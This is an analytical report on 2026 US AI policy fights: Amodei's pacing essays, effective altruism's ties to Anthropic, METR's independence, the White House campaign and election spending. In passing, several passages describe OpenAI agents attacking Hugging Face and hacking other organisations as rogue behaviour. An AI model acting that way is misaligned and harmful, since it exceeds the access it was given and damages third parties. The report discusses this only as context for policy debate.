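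In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first, that the benefits were great and that companies could build AI safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely, which is a conditional pause, but he stated no test for it. He proposed federal legislation with risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement and some means of pacing the frontier. The first three are the kind of frontier regulation that California or Illinois had already considered.

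In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz wanted Amodei to say whether he would favour a pause that included every relevant country. The New Indian Express reports that Amodei's September essay listed a full pause as the highest of four possible levels of agreement with China.

### Anthropic's ties to effective altruism

Amodei's opponents attributed his essay to his ties to effective altruism. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* on a memo they had obtained, which was circulating in the White House and named him among the people who built the effective altruist network. He did not found the movement, but Anthropic has had close ties to it from the beginning.

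Anthropic's early money came largely from donors associated with effective altruism. In 2021 Jaan Tallinn led a $124 million round that Dustin Moskovitz joined. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX invested about $500 million, and its bankruptcy estate later sold the stake. Amazon and Google have since invested billions, so these early investors matter more to Anthropic's history than to its present finances.

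Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who now works there too. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses some of the company's directors. Its first five trustees included Zachary Robinson, who now runs the Centre for Effective Altruism; Jason Matheny of RAND; and Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center.

Anthropic's leaders say they do not belong to the effective altruism movement. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." Amanda Askell, a philosopher who helps write the principles for Anthropic's model Claude, said effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization". Curi and Caputo report that Dario Amodei has also denied being a member. These denials are hard to test, because the movement has no membership list and the company, which was preparing to sell shares, had a commercial reason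 to avoid an unpopular label. They are compatible with Anthropic's ties to the movement, since people can share investors, relatives and worries with a movement without considering themselves part of it.

Ties to effective altruism don't reliably predict what Anthropic will do, either. Holly Elmore, who has a background in effective altruism, spoke at a protest outside the company's office in March 2026, as Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports. She wanted Anthropic to stop, which Amodei thinks would be a mistake.

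### Did effective altruists plan the campaign?

In October 2026 The Stanford Review, a student newspaper that the investor Peter Thiel co-founded, accused Silicon Valley's effective altruists of a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. It argued that the movement had used the Hugging Face attack, the staff letter and Coxon's resignation to do this. The table lists the newspaper's main evidence.

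| Evidence | What else is relevant | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, helped organise the staff letter | Reuters reported this on the day | Open organisation of one letter |
| Page Hedley of Guidelight was a director at Longview Philanthropy and advises an institute that Coefficient Giving mostly funds | He also once worked at OpenAI | Shared people and funders |
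| Steven Adler of Guidelight donated to a political committee whose money comes mainly from a group that Anthropic funds | He also once worked at OpenAI | A shared political preference |
| The Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute support Encode | Tallinn mainly funds the first and co-founded the second | Shared funders |
| The METR and Redwood Research staff who investigated the attack have ties to effective altruism | OpenAI had disclosed the attack five weeks earlier | Shared people |
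| Two members of Congress with donations from Anthropic introduced AI bills on 23 July | Companies cannot legally donate to federal candidates, so the money came from employees or a committee | Possible access to two politicians |
| The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his thread, and Nathan Calvin of Encode reposted the thread within 15 minutes | Newspapers often agree a publication time with a source | Planned publicity, and perhaps advance notice to Encode |

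Several of these links are weaker than the article suggests. It connects Hedley to Bankman-Fried because the FTX Future Fund gave Longview $17.9 million, but FTX collapsed in 2022 and Hedley became a director in 2024. It counts Adler's work at the Roots of Progress Institute as a tie to effective altruism, although that institute promotes technological progress. It also says that Tallinn leads the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded but does not run.

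The article's most important error is describing the letter as a call on the government to slow AI development. The signatories asked only for the tools to do so. The difference matters because the alleged plan was for a mandatory slowdown, which many signatories had not agreed to.

The many personal connections are weak evidence of a plan, because few people work on catastrophic risk from AI and a large share of them know one another. Suppose, as an invented figure, that 90% of the people qualified to investigate a rogue AI have some tie to effective altruism. An investigator would then have such a tie 90% of the time without any plan, and perhaps 100% of the time if conspirators chose the investigators. Finding the tie therefore multiplies the odds of a plan by only 100 ÷ 90, or about 1.1.

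Coxon's announcement is the best evidence of coordination. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, so the people who reposted his thread within minutes had probably heard about it from him or from someone he told. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, was one of them. But the article gives no evidence that Amodei knew of Coxon's plans, and Coxon was accusing Amodei's company of recklessness. Anyone who leaves a famous company to warn the public also has reason to contact a newspaper first.

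The order of events also fits poorly with a premeditated campaign. Hugging Face detected the attack and OpenAI confirmed it, and neither belongs to the supposed network. The organisers of the letter may well have been preparing it before the disclosure, since a week is a short time to collect more than a thousand signatures from rival companies. Anthropic had already asked the major labs in June to consider a coordinated pause, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. Jay Obernolte, one of the two members of Congress, introduced what the Review calls an amended version of his bill, so he too had presumably started earlier. These people had been planning openly for some time, and the attack drew attention to them.

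The chiefs who endorsed Amodei are also unlikely recruits to effective altruism. Altman lost his job for several days in November 2023 when a board that included two directors with ties to the movement voted to remove him. People close to the movement were also arguing publicly about tactics like Coxon's. Scott Alexander supports campaigning for a global pause but opposes urging employees to quit or companies to stop alone, while Mowshowitz, in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, thinks that quitting and raising the alarm obviously works.

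The Review's article quotes no reply from Hedley, Adler, Encode or METR, and cites no message, shared draft or instruction from a funder connecting the letter, the investigation, the resignation and the essay. The evidence shows only that Guidelight and Encode organised the letter together, that Coxon planned his publicity, and that many of the people involved share friends and donors.

### Whether METR is too close to Anthropic

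METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Amodei named it as an example of the evaluators he wanted inside every frontier company, and critics quickly questioned its independence. Townhall, a conservative website, summarised a New York Post report that called METR part of Anthropic's circle.

The facts behind this charge are mostly accurate. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center under Christiano, who had shared a home with Amodei and was later one of Anthropic's first trustees. Ajeya Cotra, who helped write the Hugging Face investigation, is married to Christiano and used to work at Coefficient Giving. Donors associated with effective altruism have supported METR's wider circle and invested in Anthropic. An accountant with similar ties to a client would at least have to disclose them.

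METR denies that it is too close to Anthropic and has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they have given it free access to models and computing. Refusing payment removes one common source of bias, but friendship and shared donors could still make an evaluator lenient. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack does not show whether it is impartial towards Anthropic, because the investigation concerned OpenAI, and one would expect a harsh report on a competitor from both an honest evaluator and one that favours Anthropic.

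Some critics say METR exaggerates the dangers of AI and is also likely to overlook them at Anthropic. An evaluator could do both, but the two biases would often conflict. Somebody who fears that AI could kill everyone has a strong motive to report a dangerous model, even if a friend built it. An evaluator is more likely to trust people they know well too much than to cover up for them deliberately.

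Evaluators also need enough access and someone to act on their findings. Mowshowitz reports that the companies have let evaluators in but have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to Amodei's comparison of evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. A bank listens to its supervisors because the government can punish it, but METR cannot punish anyone. A law could address both problems by letting a public agency appoint several competing evaluators, requiring them to disclose their ties and attaching penalties to their findings.

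### The regulatory-capture argument

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. A government can do things for a company that it cannot do for itself, such as keeping competitors out of the market. A few large firms can gain a lot from such rules and can easily organise to get them, while each customer loses too little to fight back.

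Critics thought Amodei's plan fitted this theory well. Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant* predicted an "AI cartel" in which compliance costs would shut out smaller competitors. A cost of $50 million a year, for example, is 10% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million but only 0.1% for one that earns $50 billion. Karpf (2026) observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that a limit on the pace of progress could also preserve the order of the race, which Anthropic was winning. Antitrust law also normally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products.

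Anthropic also had a more immediate motive, as it was preparing to sell shares at a target valuation of $2 trillion. In TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, an analyst said that investors were paying partly for the company's reputation for safety. Altman said this was an "ill-advised moment" for OpenAI to go public. Karpf noted that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale.

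Amodei's November proposals answer part of this criticism. He wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, and said complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. He also wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". An industry trying to capture its regulator would more likely ask for one lenient national rule and immunity from liability. Lawmakers can also exempt small firms, as California did by applying most of SB 53 only to developers with over $500 million in revenue.

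Stigler's theory is about who benefits from a rule, so it cannot establish whether the danger is real. Compulsory crash tests may favour large carmakers and still save lives. If frontier AI is as dangerous as Amodei believes, the risk of capture is a reason for governments to set the limits themselves, and Karpf's main complaint was that the industry cannot be trusted to restrain itself. Townhall preferred to enforce existing laws against fraud, price fixing and other harms. Those laws mostly apply after the damage is done, so they offer little protection against a catastrophe that no company could afford to pay for.

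The antitrust waiver remains the hardest part to defend. It has an innocent explanation, since *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) had already described real concern inside the labs that working together on safety would attract antitrust scrutiny. A narrow waiver could let companies share test results and agree on safeguards under official supervision, but still forbid them to discuss prices or customers. However, an agreement to improve models more slowly restricts competition by design, so any waiver that allowed one would also benefit the companies already in front.

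## The Trump administration's campaign against effective altruism

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Donald Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed effective altruists for Americans' distrust of AI ten months before Amodei published his September essay. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reported Sacks's claim that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured the distrust with about $1 billion from wealthy effective altruists. In September 2026 the Pentagon and Trump's political allies made the same charge against people who wanted to slow AI down.

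### Sacks's billion dollars

Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI. She traced much of their money to Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried. By her count, these donors had given more than $1 billion to study or reduce that risk, and Open Philanthropy had given by far the most. She concluded that the movement was top-down.

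The total is plausible, since Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, expected to commit that much in 2026 alone. Sacks called it "propaganda money", but a good deal of it pays for technical research. As evidence that it had changed people's minds, he cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents and only 39% of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. China and the United States also differ in censorship, economic growth and much else, so the gap is very weak evidence of the grants' effect. Sacks would have needed to compare otherwise similar countries that received very different amounts of this money.

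Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that it wanted to realise AI's "huge potential upsides" as well as manage its risks. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, objected more specifically that most people worried about cheating, bias and lost jobs, while the billionaires worried about extinction. If the donors had bought public opinion, the public would probably share the donors' fears.

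### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

Sacks left his post in March 2026 to co-chair a White House council on technology, but he remained influential. *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by the Hindustan Times, described how Trump responded to the calls for a slowdown. On 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay, Trump declared that the country needed no AI regulation other than a "strong and smart president". He also wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China. Hours later he phoned in to a live recording of the podcast that Sacks co-hosts, where Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put him on speaker. Trump told the audience that AI would not take over the world. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) quotes him as saying, "The whole thing is a hoax."

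Trump was attacking fear of AI in general, but the Pentagon attacked effective altruism by name. A post on X from the account of the department's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, put the words "Americanism, not effective altruism" over a picture of Trump saluting. Michael told Fox News that the push for AI safety "comes from a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". In another message, the Pentagon promised that the United States would never be "an effective-altruist country". Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, described the posts as part of an effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

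Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has called the philosophy "defective altruism". Forlini also quotes his complaint about "sanctimonious rhetoric" meant to "strong arm the United States military into submission". That complaint seems to be about Anthropic's refusal in February 2026 to let the military use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human intervention, rather than about the pace of AI. The Pentagon was already in a dispute with Amodei's company when he called for a slowdown, and the Pentagon's posts may reflect that dispute as much as any view about regulation.

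### The memo

In the week of 21 September a memo attacking effective altruism circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo, who obtained it, reported that its author was a political adviser to Trump who does not work for the White House. Some later accounts left this out, including one by AFP in November that called it "a White House memo". The memo is good evidence of what one of Trump's allies wanted him to believe, but the government did not issue it and nobody has reported that he adopted it as policy.

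The memo's title described it as an opposition research file, which campaigns compile to damage a rival. According to the memo, effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". It also mentions abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds, without directly connecting them to Amodei. Curi and Caputo's sources said that Trump's surrogates regard Amodei as an easy target because of his politics and his warnings about AI. One official said the White House had earlier advised against a meeting between the two men because "Dario's a little too weird".

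The memo exaggerates Amodei's part in building the movement, but he was closer to it than his recent denials suggest. According to madata.gr's *Η Anthropic, η «υπόσχεση του 10%» και ο Αποτελεσματικός Αλτρουισμός*, he was the 43rd person on Giving What We Can's register of pledges. He signed as a graduate student, around 2010.

### Four steps from donors to deregulation

Nobody in the administration set out the whole argument in one place, but statements by Sacks, Michael, Trump and the memo's author fit together roughly as follows.

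1. Effective altruists pay for much of the work on AI safety.
2. Their values are foreign to most Americans.
3. Slowing AI down would help China.
4. The government should therefore reject calls to regulate AI.

The claim about money is true, and Coefficient Giving publishes many of the grants that prove it. *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push* (Mizell, 2026) presented the same funding on Fox News as the source of a coordinated campaign. But unions, parents' groups and residents who oppose data centres also want limits on AI, and most have no known connection to these donors.

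The claim about values is partly true. Most Americans probably don't consider the interests of shrimp or of people living a thousand years from now when they donate. But the memo misdescribes the movement's priorities. Effective altruists give abroad mainly because a donation saves more lives there, and they spend far less on animals than on global health. People can also want protection from a disaster that would kill Americans without accepting any of the movement's unusual values.

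Whether a slowdown would help China depends on who slows down and by how much. If only American companies stopped, Chinese companies might catch up in about six months, according to a guess by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's team. If a safety review instead delayed every American release by two weeks while work on the next model continued, the lead would shrink from about 26 weeks to 24. Amodei's plan also includes an agreement with China, which would fail on its own terms if only the United States complied.

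Many effective altruists also support export controls that keep advanced chips out of China. In a letter on the website of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), six Republican members cite a report that Chinese and Russian state media have been campaigning against those controls. On this issue, the people accused of helping Beijing oppose its position.

The conclusion would not follow even if every premise were true. A donor's odd values are a reason to check the research they funded, but someone still has to check it, and the source of the funding doesn't affect how dangerous AI is. The argument also assumes that all regulation is a way of slowing AI down, though the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois let companies keep developing it. A better argument against regulation would compare the harm a rule prevents with how much of the lead it would give up. Sacks came closer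 to this in September, when he said that product-liability law and measures against fraud were largely sufficient, a claim that can be disputed without discussing effective altruism.

### Who is entitled to know about the money

The campaign does raise two questions that supporters of AI safety should answer. One is whether there is enough disclosure, since a congressman who hears from a Horizon fellow may not know who ultimately pays that person. The other is whether two people as rich as Moskovitz and Cari Tuna should be able to shape a whole field of policy research, however good their intentions.

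Some on the left share these concerns. *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026), published in the left-leaning New Republic, argued that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified their hoarding of wealth. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy" and "dangerous". The sums are also growing. Madata.gr reports that at least 50 current and former Anthropic employees, investors and executives have signed the 10% pledge, and cites an estimate that the pledges of three co-founders alone are worth about $6 billion. That is six times what Coefficient Giving directed to all causes in 2025.

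Disclosure rules would address much of this if they applied to everyone who tries to influence AI policy. Donors to Horizon would have to identify themselves, and the industry would have to disclose its spending. Greg Brockman, a senior executive at OpenAI, and his wife have given $25 million to Trump and organisations associated with him, and Huang has contributed to the new White House ballroom. Rejecting AI regulation would not make any of these donors easier to trace.

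### The officials who wanted more oversight

The administration officials who have pushed hardest for AI oversight include White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. Nobody has reported that any of them has ties to effective altruism, so it is hard to portray them as recruits to the movement.

In the spring of 2026 White House staff spent months preparing an executive order that would have required a lengthy government review of AI models. In May Sacks persuaded Trump to scrap it in a last-minute call, according to the Journal's account in the Hindustan Times. The decision surprised Wiles and Bessent, who later got Trump to sign a shorter version. Bessent was worried that AI-led cyberattacks could wreck the banking system. Officials had become alarmed when Anthropic previewed its Mythos model, which attackers could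 use for this, and OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face in July alarmed them further. They began meeting almost daily. The National Security Agency and the CIA took part in some of the assessments, and health officials sometimes joined the discussions of biological weapons.

The officials had regular calls with Altman and with executives at Anthropic, so people close to effective altruism may have influenced them indirectly. But a Treasury secretary would already know that a cyberattack on the banks would be bad, and the government's own intelligence agencies could advise him on how likely it was.

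During the summer, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind promoted another plan, for an industry-funded body that would set standards for AI much as the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority does for brokers. Mark Zuckerberg, Huang and Elon Musk told Trump they opposed it, partly because it might concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Trump declined to set it up. The objection was reasonable and had nothing to do with effective altruism. Vice President JD Vance was similarly suspicious of Amodei's proposals. He said it felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse" when so many AI companies begged the government to regulate them.

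Some officials were also suspicious of Sacks, and privately looked into whether he could profit from blocking regulation. When he joined the government, the Office of Government Ethics had made his firm sell some of its AI holdings, but not all. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight raised the same concern about Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic. A financial interest is a good reason for disclosure and caution in both cases, but it doesn't prove that either man is wrong about AI.

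### What Singer and Robinson replied

Peter Singer wrote that he first took the Pentagon's post for satire. In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, he accused the memo's author of digging up his most controversial opinions on other subjects without showing that they had influenced the movement. The memo called him the movement's philosophical point of reference, which he considered an exaggeration. He also said he had often criticised effective altruists for paying too much attention to the risk of extinction from AI. He thought the administration had misunderstood a movement that aims to save lives and reduce suffering.

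Singer supported this with the movement's 2024 survey. He said 61% of respondents would use the movement's resources to relieve present suffering, while 35% preferred long-term causes. These figures appear to be shares of the resources that respondents would allocate, not shares of the respondents, but they still show a movement with several priorities. His second reply, *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (Singer, 2026), was more combative. He wrote that donors guided by evaluators like GiveWell had directed $1.4 billion to charities that should save more than 340,000 lives, and contrasted this with the administration's cuts to foreign aid.

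In the same article Singer said effective altruists had "inspired leaders at AI labs" to call for pacing. He meant this as praise, but in saying it he conceded part of what Michael had alleged. They disagree mainly about whether the influence was bad. Singer thinks it was good because the movement was right. Effective altruists warned a decade ago that AI might not obey people, and in 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked other organisations. The hacks are much stronger evidence for that warning than for a forecast of extinction, which Singer does not make.

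Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism was more conciliatory. He told AFP that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes" and that its members could explain them better. He saw the attention as an opportunity because people were curious, and he pointed to attendance at an October conference in New York as a sign of recovery after FTX. Better explanations may help with people who have only vaguely heard of the movement's concern for shrimp, but they are less likely to sway the memo's author, since people who compile opposition research are not usually looking for them. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, thought the movement was right to have no spokesperson, even if that meant "sometimes the story doesn't get told".

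### The Economist's worry

In an early October editorial, The Economist called effective altruism "admirable, but dangerous". The Hindustan Times carried the piece under the title *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*. The Economist praised the movement's charity and its record in predicting the progress of AI, and thought critics were attacking effective altruists because that was easier than answering their arguments. But it distrusted calculations about trillions of future people, in which the margins of error are enormous and a tiny chance of extinction can outweigh the needs of people alive today. It also feared that people who reason this way lose sight of individual dignity.

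Trump's officials think effective altruists will stifle AI, but The Economist's greatest fear was that they will control it, because some of those who work in Silicon Valley believe only they can be trusted with it. It added that effective altruists had probably sped up the technology by helping to start OpenAI and Anthropic. If the danger is that they will control AI, the obvious remedy is to give outsiders power over the AI companies, which Sacks has worked to prevent.

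### Opinion during the campaign

Americans were uneasy about AI before the Pentagon's posts and remained so afterwards. Singer cites a March 2026 Ipsos poll in which 66% of American adults agreed that AI development needed to be slowed. In September a Politico poll found that 63% thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Forlini wrote that opposition to AI seemed to have grown since the administration began its attacks. The Politico result also weakens Adelstein's reply to Sacks, because most of the public now says it shares the billionaires' worry to some degree.

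None of this shows what effect the campaign had. The two polls asked different questions, so the drop from 66% to 63% doesn't show that opinion changed. The campaign also coincided with Coxon's resignation, Amodei's essay and new reports about rogue agents, any of which could have frightened people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50% of people feared AI in August, and that the news would have raised this to 65% without the campaign but raised it only to 60% with it. A pollster would find a ten-point increase, and the campaign would seem to have backfired even though it reduced fear. To measure the effect, a pollster could show the Pentagon's post to a random half of a sample and then ask everybody the same questions.

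Singer also cites a finding by The Economist that most people familiar with effective altruism's principles support it. Those people are a self-selected minority, and the campaign was presumably meant for the majority who had never heard of effective altruism, or for Trump himself.

### The investigations into foreign money

The investigations of AI opponents that Republicans in Congress have requested concern China. On 21 July the six House members asked the Justice Department to find out whether foreign-linked groups that campaign on AI were breaking disclosure laws. They focused mainly on Neville Roy Singham, a businessman based in Shanghai, and the Marxist and socialist organisations he is said to fund. They did not name any group linked to effective altruism.

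Two House committee chairmen, Jason Smith and John Moolenaar, made a similar request to the Treasury and the tax authorities on 22 September, according to RedState's *Congress Follows the Money Behind Anti-Data Center Push* (2026). They alleged that Singham's network had moved $278 million into American advocacy groups. They also cited a report that tied the Party for Socialism and Liberation to 21 campaigns against data centres in 14 states, and asked whether donor-advised funds had hidden money directed from abroad. RedState's account does not mention effective altruists, and an alliance between them and a Marxist party would be surprising because their largest donor co-founded Facebook.

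There is some evidence of Chinese interference in these disputes. In June OpenAI banned two clusters of accounts, probably run from China, that had used ChatGPT in apparent covert campaigns about American AI policy. One cluster produced posts blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. But OpenAI said the operators were exploiting existing arguments, and it did not describe ordinary opposition as foreign-directed.

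As of December 2026, neither Congress nor the Justice Department appears to have opened an inquiry into groups linked to effective altruism. The chairmen's question about donor-advised funds could lead to one, because American donors who support AI safety use the same funds.

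## The 2026 elections and the demands put to the new Congress

In the November 2026 congressional elections, people in the AI industry paid for campaigns on both sides of the regulation debate. Investors and an OpenAI executive funded Leading the Future, which wants light national rules. Anthropic was the largest known donor to Public First, which wants stricter ones. People linked to effective altruism also gave to the stricter side, but only a little of their money is identifiable in the records.

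### The two networks

Both networks work through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on federal elections because of a 2010 Supreme Court decision, as the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) explains. A super PAC must name its donors to the Federal Election Commission, but each network also has a non-profit arm that can keep its donors secret.

In its filing for August to December 2025, Leading the Future (2026) reported receiving $50.3 million. By 14 October 2026 its total had reached $75.98 million, according to Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* (2026). Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) lists $25 million each from the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and $12.5 million each from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. Their combined $75 million was more than 99% of what Leading the Future had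 raised by the end of March. None of the four is known as an effective altruist donor.

The network claimed much more, telling NOTUS (2026) that it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 alone, but that total includes its affiliated committees and non-profits. Leading the Future has a Democratic arm, Think Big, and a Republican arm, American Mission. It had paid out $52.16 million by mid-October, of which $47 million went to other committees. Adding its payments to the advertising those committees bought with them counts the same dollars twice.

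Two former members of Congress, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, lead Public First. Its non-profit, Public First Action, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First spent more than $63 million on the elections by its own count, and that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million.

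Public First's figures are not quite consistent. According to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*, the group is not allowed to use Anthropic's donations to influence elections, which would leave only $40 million of the $80 million for candidates. Either other donors gave more later, or the $63 million includes work that does not legally count as influencing an election. The restriction may also have little effect, since Anthropic's money can pay for the group's other work, freeing other donors' money for candidates.

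How much of this money came from effective altruists depends on how one classifies Anthropic. If its $40 million counts because of its founders' ties to the movement, effective altruists gave at least half of what Public First Action raised. But Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the rules, so its gifts are a poor measure of effective altruist giving. Many of the other donors are anonymous, so nobody outside the group can calculate how much of the rest came from effective altruists. The best-documented sum is the much smaller $2.5 million that a committee called DREAM NYC spent on one race in New York.

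### Alex Bores's race

Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, ran in the Democratic primary for a safe House seat in Manhattan. He wanted independent safety tests for frontier models and a possible "kill switch" to shut AI down in an emergency. He was the only candidate Leading the Future opposed. The network seems to have copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent over $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024, partly to frighten other politicians.

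| Spender | Source of the money | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | Public First's network | For Bores | Over $13 million |
| You Can Push Back | Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency executive | For Bores | $3.3 million |
| DREAM NYC | AI workers and people linked to effective altruism and AI safety | For Bores | $2.5 million |
| Employees of AI companies | Their own donations to his campaign | For Bores | Over $450,000 |
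| Think Big | Mostly Leading the Future | Against Bores | Over $8 million |
| Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor | His own fortune | For Micah Lasher, Bores's main opponent | At least $10 million |

Super PACs concerned with AI safety spent more than $19 million for Bores, over twice what Leading the Future spent against him. Including Bloomberg's money, the two sides spent roughly the same amount. DREAM NYC supplied about 13% of the $19 million, and only some of its backers have ties to effective altruism.

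One of Leading the Future's main lines of attack, unrelated to AI regulation, was to run advertisements criticising Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company whose technology immigration officers use for deportations. Palantir's co-founder Joe Lonsdale was one of Leading the Future's own backers. According to Common Dreams' *‘What Oligarchy Looks Like’* (2026), current and former Palantir employees called one advertisement deceptive because the company was much less involved in deportations when Bores was there.

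Advertisements in other districts were just as unrelated to AI and gave voters almost no information about what the donors wanted from Congress. The Los Angeles Times quotes one that praised an Oregon Democrat for standing up to drug companies and another that repeated Donald Trump's praise of a Utah Republican.

Lasher won on 23 June with about 39% of the vote, against about 35% for Bores. Leading the Future got the result it wanted, but its money may not have caused it. Lasher had the support of Governor Kathy Hochul and of Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman. On the prediction market Kalshi, Bores's chance of winning rose from 10% when Leading the Future entered the race to 31% the day before the vote, so the attacks may even have helped him by making him better known. His supporters' money is an equally doubtful explanation for the rise, since much of it arrived late. Lasher was not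 an obvious ally of the industry either, since he favoured a national moratorium on data centres and promised not to take his cues from either AI company.

The race had a clearer effect on Leading the Future's donors. Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected, NDTV Profit reports. In October a spokesman for Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the super PAC had named, said Conway would not give again.

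### What happened in November

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) described the result as partly a rejection of Silicon Valley's donors. Elon Musk spent about $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly every statewide race. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect there, campaigned on voters' unease about data centres. So did Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio two years after Fairshake helped to defeat him.

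In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, but HR News' *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) notes that voters did not yet rank AI among the issues that decided their vote. Even Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours who wants Congress to act on AI, thought the issue was perhaps the fourth or fifth largest cause of the backlash against Republicans.

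Local votes on data centres concerned a narrower issue. Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control*, counts about 45 ballot measures, of which about 33 restrictive ones passed. NDTV Profit reports that 43 cities voted for restrictions. The campaigners did well on either count, but the main complaints were practical ones such as electricity bills.

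Both networks claimed success. Leading the Future's candidates won 41 of 48 races, with two undecided in the first reports, and Public First's won 10 of 17. These win rates are weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats who were likely to win without its help.

Donations did not guarantee agreement either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI rules that the group's funders opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. Public First's winners include Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who helped design Colorado's AI law. Having two members of Congress who know how to write such laws may matter more to Public First than its overall election record.

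The general election was a poor test of the networks' power. They put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races, according to an analysis by The Intercept, as reported by HR News. The largest sum in such a race was the $4.8 million that two committees in or close to Leading the Future's network spent on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. She lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points.

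### The votes a bill would need

Ten days after the election, Wiblin published a plan for what the new Congress should do about AI. He expected Democrats to hold 56 seats in the Senate, presumably counting independents who vote with them, and at least 250 in the House. Senators can block most bills by prolonging debate, known as a filibuster, unless 60 senators vote to end it. Trump opposes binding AI regulation, and Congress can override his veto only with a two-thirds vote in each house.

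| Hurdle | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending a filibuster | 60 of 100 senators | 56 | 4 |
| Overriding a veto in the Senate | 67 of 100 senators | 56 | 11 |
| Overriding a veto in the House | 290 of 435 members | 250 | 40 |

Eleven Republicans would be a quarter of their party's 44 senators, and 40 would be more than a fifth of its House members. Those numbers are enough only if every Democrat votes for the bill. Each Democrat who votes against it adds one to the number of Republicans required. If six Democratic senators voted against it, an override would take 17 Republican senators, or nearly two in five.

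A moderate bill seems able to attract four Republican senators. Wiblin names Josh Hawley and John Kennedy among those who have led on AI, and John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar before the election. The four might not all support the same text. Winning eleven would be much harder, and Wiblin thinks a bill weak enough to do so might not be worth passing.

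### The 80,000 Hours plan

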